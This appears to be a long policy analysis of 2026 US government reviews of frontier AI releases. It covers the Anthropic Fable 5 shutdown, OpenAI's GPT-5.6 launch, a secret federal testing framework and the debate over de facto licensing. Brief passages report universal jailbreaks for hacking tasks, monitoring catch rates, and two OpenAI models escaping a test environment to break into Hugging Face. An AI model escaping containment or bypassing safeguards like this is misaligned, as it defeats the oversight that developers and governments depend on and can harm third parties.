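In the announcement, OpenAI also said it had chosen "a phased release" partly because of the uncertainty left by benchmarks, which cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That reason has nothing to do with the government, so OpenAI might have staged the launch in some form anyway. The officials contributed the short list and approved each name on it.

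### What changed before the general release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part, and he described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the general release on July 7 and began widening the preview worldwide. The general release took place on July 9.

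Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. The July 9 system card differs in several places from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which came out with the limited launch:

- The July card adds that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. They also stop some harmless requests, which users can retry on a weaker model.
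- Vetted security professionals, who can use more of the model's hacking ability, must now turn on stronger account protection to keep that access.
- OpenAI says it is taking further steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions".

OpenAI does not attribute any of these changes to the government. The restriction on jurisdictions is consistent with the concern about foreign users in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but that does not show that officials demanded it. One of the main safeguard measurements barely changed. In OpenAI's own tests, its monitoring system caught 81.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in June and 80.6% in July.

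The July card also reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find more. Its testers could see the exact policy wording and watch the safeguards react in real time, which real attackers cannot do. Even so, the finding makes the two June cases harder to reconcile, because officials had forced Fable 5 offline over what Anthropic called a narrow bypass, not a universal one. If resistance to jailbreaks was the standard, it is not clear why GPT-5.6 met it and Fable 5 did not. CAISI may have had good technical reasons, but other developers would need to see them to learn anything from the result.

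### How the case compares with Anthropic's

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Instrument | Binding export-control letter, with criminal and civil penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Stated ground | Possible use by foreign military intelligence, according to the letter; a jailbreak, according to officials | Capability on a par with Mythos and the need to check safeguards, according to unnamed sources |
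| Length of restriction | 18 days for Fable 5; longer for many Mythos 5 customers | 13 days |
| Effect on customers | Every user lost both models within hours | About 20 companies got early access; the rest waited |

The timing made the biggest difference to customers. Businesses had already built Fable 5 into their products when it became unavailable, whereas OpenAI's customers were waiting for a new model and could keep using GPT-5.5. The difference in how long access was restricted is smaller than it appears for Fable 5 but larger for Mythos 5, which Quartz reported was still limited to a narrow set of American organizations on the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

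The government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 with a binding order and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a request, but officials cited similar concerns about how each model could help hackers and who might gain access to it. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to its approved partners, and Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 organizations. Both companies ended up serving customers from a list that officials controlled.

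### Whether OpenAI complied because of Anthropic

OpenAI accepted the restrictions two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the latest models from Anthropic, which had argued with the administration. Several pieces of evidence suggest that this influenced OpenAI's decision. The man who telephoned Altman had also written to Anthropic. The Next Web reported that industry representatives had told Politico they were afraid even to press the White House for clarity, because lobbying too hard might bring export controls or other retaliation. A policy adviser who works with the major laboratories described them as "walking on eggshells". The administration had also publicly blamed Anthropic's conduct for the controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a former Trump official warned that the president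 would force changes on any company that was slow to address problems.

Fear of export controls probably does not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline and had its own reasons for a staged launch. Fear better explains why OpenAI later accepted customer-by-customer approval, which it had not expected and did not like. Altman said that complying was the quickest way to a general release. That is compatible with fear, because refusing would have been slower only if officials had some way to stop the model, as they had just done with Anthropic's.

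Anthropic's experience also gave OpenAI a reason to want more than informal assurances. Anthropic says officials had approved the launch of Fable 5, but Commerce acted against it anyway. After seeing this, OpenAI could reasonably have decided to wait until every interested agency had agreed. This is an inference from the order of events, since neither OpenAI's announcement nor Altman's quoted remarks name export controls as the reason for complying.

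### Earlier notice to the government

OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed officials before June 12, but they offered more afterward. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington and delayed its general release until the talks were over. Anthropic promised earlier access and resources for testing as part of regaining its models. Altman expected OpenAI's next release to go "much smoother" because the company now understood the process.

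It is harder to show that other developers changed their behaviour in response. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI's testing agreements with CAISI date from May 5 (AI Law Wiki, 2026), more than a month before the Anthropic order. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, other laboratories were likely to face the same process as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their trade association was preparing a joint push for a formal framework, and its policy head, Paul Lekas, warned that companies would keep getting unpredictable treatment unless they could agree on a standard approach to safety.

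Altman told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Speed depends partly on CAISI, which would have to handle more models as more developers came forward early. Axios reported that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan assigned it.

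## The federal testing framework that was finished but not published

After the two interventions in June, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a regular process. Trump's June 2 order had promised one in the form of a voluntary framework for testing covered frontier models, due on August 1. Officials finished the framework on time but declined to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people familiar with a White House briefing on August 4 and from a list of documents that the government later refused to release.

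### Who drafted the framework and who saw it

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly returned edits, according to the law blog Data Privacy + Security Insider. Politico dated the edits to late July (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, 2026).

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps had begun. The official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than those three. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Observers had expected to read it because the June order classifies the benchmarking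 process and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. The official said that just because documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day, White House staff went over the framework with selected companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading developers had not seen the details before they arrived. That is consistent with the reports of joint edits only if Semafor's sources meant the final text.

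Officials told the companies that the framework would stay private, although they planned a public event later in August to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Firms outside the meeting therefore had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without seeing its terms, and people in the industry told Semafor that such firms might not take part.

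### What leaked about its contents

Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework applies to closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The June order had based coverage on a classified measure of hacking ability. "National security risk" may be shorthand for that measure, or it may let officials consider other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

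Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials told the companies that the review might later cover open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The exemption spares open-weight developers a possible delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", Nolan reported. The exemption also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US policymakers.

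A review can last up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and no single office is in charge. Restricting staff access could be a real burden for a company that uses its unreleased models in its own work, but Nolan pointed out that earlier proposals had largely neglected the risks of such internal use. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

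Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This lets testers examine roughly what customers will get, including safeguards, but a developer may learn of an objection only after paying for the training and planning the launch. The June order lets a company ask whether a model still in development is covered, though nobody has reported how quickly officials must answer.

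The leaks omit most of what a company would need to plan for a review. None gives the capability threshold or the tests, which are classified. They also do not reveal when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, what counts as grounds for objecting, or how a developer could appeal. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argued that the GPT-5.6 launch had already exposed the gaps in the time limit.

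The framework is only seven pages long, so it may not settle all of these points. Some people at the August 4 meeting felt they had received little guidance, while others said that was because the framework would change with the technology. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box". Publishing the text would put small companies on the same footing as large ones, but if its main terms are undefined, neither could use it to predict which models officials will hold back.

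### The refused requests for the document

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal basis. It used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, filed his own request and told the Daily Signal that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

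The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not acknowledge the request within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite it. The group sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

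In court, Protect Democracy argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, since the order did not call for classifying it and officials had already shown it to private companies. It said that developers were then putting new models through the review, so a late disclosure would be of little use. It also said that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. A week later, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups also asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

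The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the government withheld everything it had found, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The government did have to supply an index of the withheld records. It lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes:

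- The framework itself, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31.
- A draft executive order dated May 24, which the government identified as the record of the framework's legal authority. It includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law.
- 28 messages, dated June 25 to September 17, telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before release. All are emails except one letter from the Commerce Department.

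The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it afterwards, or the official may have been imprecise. The government also claimed an exemption that covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. Hammond had argued in August that the offices involved have no executive privilege to invoke.

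Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. The government does not appear to have published any part of the framework since then.

### The senators' questions

On the day the White House announced the framework, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions about how it decides to restrict a model. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was undermining American competitiveness (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns in June and said the government could not be passive after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, but they wanted Congress to write the review process into law.

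The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No reply appears to be public. Information from other sources answers only a few of their questions, and only partly.

| What the senators asked | What had come out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What standards and public process decide whether a model is risky enough to restrict? | A leaked definition whose main terms are unclear |
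| Which laws allow the restrictions, and will officials use export controls on foreigners inside the United States again? | A withheld draft order from May, cited as the record of the framework's legal authority |
| Which agencies and officials decide? | The NSA director decides which models are covered; officials from several bodies conduct the review |
| Can independent experts take part in the benchmarking? | No public answer |
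| Can a company get notice, present evidence, or appeal? | No public answer |
| What are the criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, and how do officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability? | No general criteria; only the commitments in Anthropic's June 30 letter |
| What authority lets officials demand changes to a model, and how do they record those demands? | No public answer; OpenAI has said only that it made "many changes" |
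| How will officials avoid cutting off US customers, allies and harmless foreign employees? | No public answer |
| Have the restrictions pushed users towards Chinese models? | No public answer |

The question about changes to a model covers informal requests as well as formal ones. If an official asks for a new safeguard while export controls are possible, a company may treat the request as an order, and there may be no document for a court or a competitor to examine later.

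The senators' last question rests on a weaker argument, that unpredictable access would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown. But Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made the problem worse.

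### The case for secrecy

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still evolving, according to the Daily Signal. Keeping the tests themselves secret is easy to justify, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to pass them without making it safer. A foreign government could also learn from the tasks which attacks worry the NSA, and perhaps which ones the agency's defences cannot yet stop. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

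One can also argue for withholding the names of trusted partners. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, and publishing the names could reveal to hackers which organizations hold an unreleased model. Neither reason explains why the rules for choosing partners should be secret, since officials could publish those without naming anyone.

De Mooy pointed to a compromise the government has used for decades. Export-control rules published the encryption key length or processor speed that would trigger a control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could publish a rough screen for AI models and keep the detailed tests secret. The obvious screen is a computing-power threshold like the one in Biden's order, but more efficient methods and further training can make a model more dangerous without crossing the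 threshold. De Mooy therefore wanted to combine a regularly updated public screen with capability tests. Companies would know when to expect a review, but not whether they would pass.

The security arguments do not justify hiding a time limit or an appeal procedure. De Mooy proposed a maximum review period, after which a model could go on sale unless officials invoked a specific law. De Mooy also proposed written reasons for each decision and yearly figures on the number and length of reviews. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from any of these. The argument that the framework is still evolving is also weak, because agencies can publish interim rules and amend them.

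The public has also been getting less information about testing in general. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The argument that licensing already exists

Critics from left and right say that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, even though the June order disclaims any such requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made an early version of this argument on the day OpenAI began its limited launch. It called the arrangement a preapproval regime and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Lee (2026) drew a similar conclusion three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*,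 reasoning that the shutdown of Fable 5 might have been about Anthropic alone, but with GPT-5.6 the government was holding back a second company's model.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed to the export controls, OpenAI's restricted launch, the "green light" officials gave for the general release, and the secret framework. It argued that no single step creates a licensing regime but that "together they amount to one". It said the action against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to every other developer, but conceded that the action itself may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

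Its larger worry is that secret criteria could be abused. It said a president could give one political party's committee early access to a new model and refuse the other, or hold back one company while letting through a rival in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the partner list and the criteria are both secret.

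*The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), written by Londoño for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño opposes a formal approval process for AI models like the Food and Drug Administration's, but thinks the current system may be worse, because a licensing agency has to decide on technical grounds within powers set by Congress, give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

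Londoño also concluded that companies refusing the "pseudo-voluntary tests" would probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case does not quite support that, because Anthropic says it let officials test the models before launch. The case shows only that a company can face severe consequences for resisting a demand to withdraw a model.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare on October 13, repeats the argument and refers in its title to a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent judgements. In October, the open questions still included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question has practical consequences for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models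 before release.

The best evidence against the argument is that the June order creates no licence and could not have created one without a statute. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics credited the order with treating AI as a security issue without demanding a "federal permission slip" for every model, according to the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*. He warned, however, that the review could still become de facto gatekeeping.

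Some critics had the opposite complaint. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), published a week before the Anthropic shutdown, said the order contained the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. That was a fair reading of the text, but Commerce soon showed that it could restrict a model without using the order.

The government can also apply pressure as a customer. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argued that federal procurement can impose the mandate that the order disclaims. An agency might buy only models that have gone through the review. A developer could still refuse and sell to other customers, so this pressure is weaker than a licensing requirement and depends on how much the developer wants government business.

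The index of withheld records gives critics evidence they did not have in the summer. In July a White House official denied that the government gave companies permission to release models. But according to the index, officials sent companies 28 messages identifying the partners they had cleared. The first is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the written procedure. The administration could answer that the June order says developers and officials will choose early partners together, and that clearing partners for a preview is different from licensing a general release. That distinction is real, but it matters less to a developer that cannot tell when the preview will end.

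### Whether any developer has gone ahead without clearance

The licensing argument would be much weaker if a company had released a covered model without clearance since June and suffered no consequences, but no such case is publicly known. OpenAI waited for officials to finish with GPT-5.6. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies also shared other models with the government before release, including Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, dated July 21. Fable 5 is not a counterexample either, because Anthropic says officials had approved the launch before Commerce moved against it.

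The last message in the index is dated September 17, so officials were still clearing partners after they finished the framework. The messages may stop on that date only because the agencies searched their files around then. The index does not identify the companies or the models.

Outsiders cannot run this test properly, because the government has not published a list of covered models. A company that released a closed model without a review might be defying the framework, or the NSA director might have decided that the model fell below the threshold. The release of a powerful open-weight model would not be evidence either way, because the framework exempts such models.

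That no company is known to have refused also does not prove that companies are acting under compulsion. Most large developers let CAISI test their models before June, and they have commercial reasons to find dangerous flaws before their customers do. But a company thinking of refusing would have to consider what happened to Anthropic. Even if it won in court, its competitors might by then have spent months selling their own models.

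## What kinds of uncertainty companies cite, and what they cost

In October, Anthropic had to tell investors what another clash with the government could do to its business. US law requires a company to describe the main risks of investing in it before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to these risks, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Lawyers write these passages partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so they list remote risks alongside likely ones. Even so, the filing is more specific than most of what executives have told reporters.

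The filing and the industry's public statements contain at least eight complaints about uncertainty. A developer may not know which models the government will review, what test those models must pass, which agency decides, or how long the decision takes. It also may not know which legal power officials might use, whether they will treat rivals the same way, whether they can withdraw a model already on sale, or how to appeal. These problems need different solutions. For instance, a published capability threshold would not help a company that wants to appeal.

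### Which models the government reviews, and what they must pass

Paul Lekas, whose trade association represents some of the leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He worried about case-by-case decisions on "any model or piece of software", which covers far more than frontier models. The unpublished framework has not settled the question. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that restrictions like those of June could spread to its other models, according to Zhou's newsletter article *The China Clause* (2026).

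A developer that expects a review may still not know what result is good enough. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that officials were using an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" to approve models. He said this was because the Republican administration had been dismissive of the risks, and so had neither prepared for this work nor hired the experts it needed. Khan worked for a Democratic president, but Anthropic made a similar complaint, that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

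Developers find it hard to schedule a launch when they don't know whether officials will review the model. If they don't know what standard it must meet, they also find it hard to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and they have a reason to make them too strict. Stricter safeguards block more harmless requests, as programmers using Fable 5 found when it came back in July.

### Which agency decides, and how long it takes

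Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) tried in mid-June to identify who was running AI policy. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic, but Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, had received Amazon's warning. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and CAISI head Chris Fall were each holding technical meetings in Washington.

Unnamed sources told Axios that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the president's team was "working closely together". Two advisers who worked on AI were also about to leave, so a company could not count on dealing with the same people over its next model. The reporters concluded that companies might find themselves "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". OpenAI had this problem a week later,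 when two White House offices agreed but Lutnick was still not satisfied.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew in June how long its restriction would last. Khan described the result as "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon start to hurt companies' profits. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by July 9, but Anthropic told investors that a future restriction might last longer.

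### Which legal power officials use, and against whom

An unnamed technology industry source warned Axios of "downstream consequences" if the government used export controls to enforce technology policy, because this sets precedents for future licensing. Besides export controls, Anthropic's IPO filing raises concerns about the White House testing framework, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the court case over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Zhou reported that the State Department's arms-export rules might also apply to Anthropic's models in limited cases.

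A company can prepare for any one of these powers, but it may never need the preparations it paid for. To comply with another order like the June 12 one without shutting out Americans, a developer would have to know every user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls for this. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, advised readers to check whether Anthropic could already restrict access by nationality, was still developing that ability, or depended on other companies for it.

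Even if a laboratory checked its customers, it would still have the problem of foreign staff. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70%, and concluded that the June order locked most of these engineers out of their own models. This overstates the effect, because the export rules do not treat permanent residents or naturalised citizens as foreign. But a laboratory with many engineers on work visas would still lose a good deal.

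Companies also got contradictory signals about selling abroad. A programme that Trump created in July 2025 was to give selected exporters of American AI faster licence reviews and help dealing with foreign governments. After the June order, Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government".

Anthropic told investors that its political engagement could leave it "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies", including through licensing restrictions and visa decisions about its staff, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Stanciuc reported that the company could also face enforcement that similar rivals might not. A review that delays only one developer by a month gives its rivals a chance to take its customers,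 whereas the same delay for every developer would leave their competitive positions roughly unchanged.

The courts have not settled whether the government singled Anthropic out. A federal district court ruled in August that the government's actions in the Pentagon dispute were retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label, according to Nolan. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

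### Whether the government can withdraw a model, and how a company can appeal

*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), published four days after the June shutdown, described the risk for investors in a headline: "The government can shut it down". Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that if the restriction was more than temporary, it was "not great news for U.S. tech firms", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in early October, that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

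Customers can react before the government acts. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. The June shutdown gave customers another reason for caution, since a business that builds a model into its software may have to rework that software if the model becomes unavailable.

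Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected speech. A company can sue, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon label, but the two sides were still in court eight months after the Pentagon applied it. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and a developer that sued to restore a model might well have replaced it with a newer one before getting a final ruling.

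### Liability and state law

Companies also find it hard to predict what they will owe if a model causes harm. No federal statute assigns that liability, so courts are working it out case by case. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to Florida's suit against OpenAI over a "defective product" and an investigation of the company by 42 state attorneys general. After the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A promise that satisfies one federal official could therefore cause trouble elsewhere.

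California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Complying with three versions costs money, but a developer can estimate the cost by reading them, which it cannot do with the federal framework.

### Why an unknown delay can cost more than a known one

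Ben Bernanke, later chair of the Federal Reserve, gave economists' standard explanation for why uncertainty about a burden can do more damage than the burden itself in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). If a company cannot get its money back after investing, it gains something by waiting, because it can still walk away if the news is bad. One consequence, which Bernanke called the "bad news principle", is that only the possible bad outcomes count in favour of waiting, since the company can still invest later if things go well. A greater risk of very bad outcomes can therefore postpone a project even if its average prospects have not changed.

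Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea into a general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year, and building only if the price goes up, is worth $773, so the company should wait even though building now is a good investment.

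The same reasoning applies to the launch of an AI model. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $1 million, and the developer spends $40 million in advance on advertising, events and the like for a fixed launch date, which it loses if the date slips. If the law requires a 30-day review, the developer schedules the launch for the end of the review and loses only the $30 million from the delay.

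Suppose instead that there is no fixed review, but officials hold back one model in three for 90 days. The average delay is still 30 days, so the average cost of delay is still $30 million. But the developer also has a one-in-three chance of losing its $40 million, which adds $13.3 million to the expected cost.

| | Average delay | Expected cost of delay | Expected lost spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
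| Known 30-day review | 30 days | $30 million | None | $30 million |
| One-in-three chance of 90 days, launch booked in advance | 30 days | $30 million | $13.3 million | $43.3 million |
| One-in-three chance of 90 days, nothing booked | 30 days | $30 million | None | $30 million |

The extra cost arises only because the developer spends the money before learning about the delay. The developer could avoid it by booking nothing until officials clear the model, but if preparing the launch then took more than about 13 days, waiting would cost more than it saved. Early notice would also remove the extra cost, but officials' preference for late submissions makes such notice less likely.

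An unpredictable system can cost a developer less than a predictable one. The example gives both systems the same average delay, but a real government might hold back far fewer models. If the chance of a 90-day delay were below about 23%, the developer would do better to take that risk than to accept a guaranteed 30-day review. Nobody outside the government can estimate the actual chance.

The example also uses the same cost for every day of delay. If a rival is likely to release a better model in the second month, the later days cost more than the early ones, and a 90-day delay costs more than three times as much as a 30-day delay. Uncertainty would then be more expensive even for a developer that had booked nothing.

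Frontier developers may invest just as much under uncertainty, contrary to the basic theory, because they think they cannot wait. Rahman reported that Anthropic has made chip and data-centre commitments that could total about $1 trillion through 2045. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve AI. For a company in that position, uncertainty is more likely to cause losses than caution, although its customers can usually wait.

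### What the restrictions have measurably cost

No published figure isolates what the June restrictions cost AI companies or their customers. Anthropic's revenue, the obvious place to look for an effect, kept growing. It took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz considered that growth slow for Anthropic, but attributed it to strong competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and Fable's data-retention terms, with a possible seasonal dip.

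These figures are a poor test of the shutdown's effect on sales. The 18-day shutdown fell entirely in the second quarter, so third-quarter revenue could reflect only lasting effects, such as customers who never came back. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it went offline. Its users could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, so Anthropic may have kept some of the sales.

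FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Its central estimate, an initial public offering in late 2026 that valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, barely changed after the order, but the forecast gave more weight to very bad outcomes. Under Bernanke's principle, that combination is a reason to hold back investment. FutureSearch reversed most of the change after Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before the forecast's median date.

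The largest loss Anthropic has alleged comes from a different government action, the Pentagon label. In its lawsuit over the label, the company said the government had put hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue at risk, according to Rahman. That is a litigant's estimate of possible harm, and even if it is right, it does not measure the cost of the export-control order.

Foreign competitors tried to benefit from the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised access without borders. Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". These offers suggest that rivals expected customers to be worried, but they don't show that many customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users'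 requests to different models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. That period is too long to isolate the effect of one order in June, and Chinese models' low prices may explain much of the change.

### Objections to the complaint

The industry contributed to the gap in regulation it now complains about by donating to Trump and lobbying against the May draft of his order. Anthropic presents itself as a supporter of regulation, but Lansing (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that it publicly opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. In its prospectus, the company also lists the risk that tighter regulation in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere move faster.

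Anthropic can reply that it was asking for a law before the June order arrived. Newcomer and Dotan (2026), writing on June 12, summed up its message that week as "Regulate us, please". In an essay that month, Amodei endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser call his endorsement a reversal of the company's long-standing position, and say the administration used "exactly that authority" on Anthropic days later. However, the administration acted through an export-control letter rather than the new statute Anthropic had requested.

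The request came far too late for Congress to act on it before June 12, but it shows that Anthropic was not objecting to government power over releases as such. Smaller companies and customers that never lobbied anyone have to plan around the same unpublished rules, whatever the large developers did in the past.

Officials could also argue that any rule they publish, such as a computing-power threshold, will soon be out of date. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want more regulation, accept that heavy-handed rules can hold back a fast-moving field and entrench the companies already in it. The economics of irreversible decisions also gives the government a reason to keep some discretion, because the spread of a dangerous capability is irreversible too, and officials benefit from waiting until they know more.

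Companies can plan around a changing threshold if they know who has the authority to change it and how much notice they will get. The developer in the invented example lost its $40 million because it learned of the delay too late. Officials could give earlier notice while continuing to update their tests.

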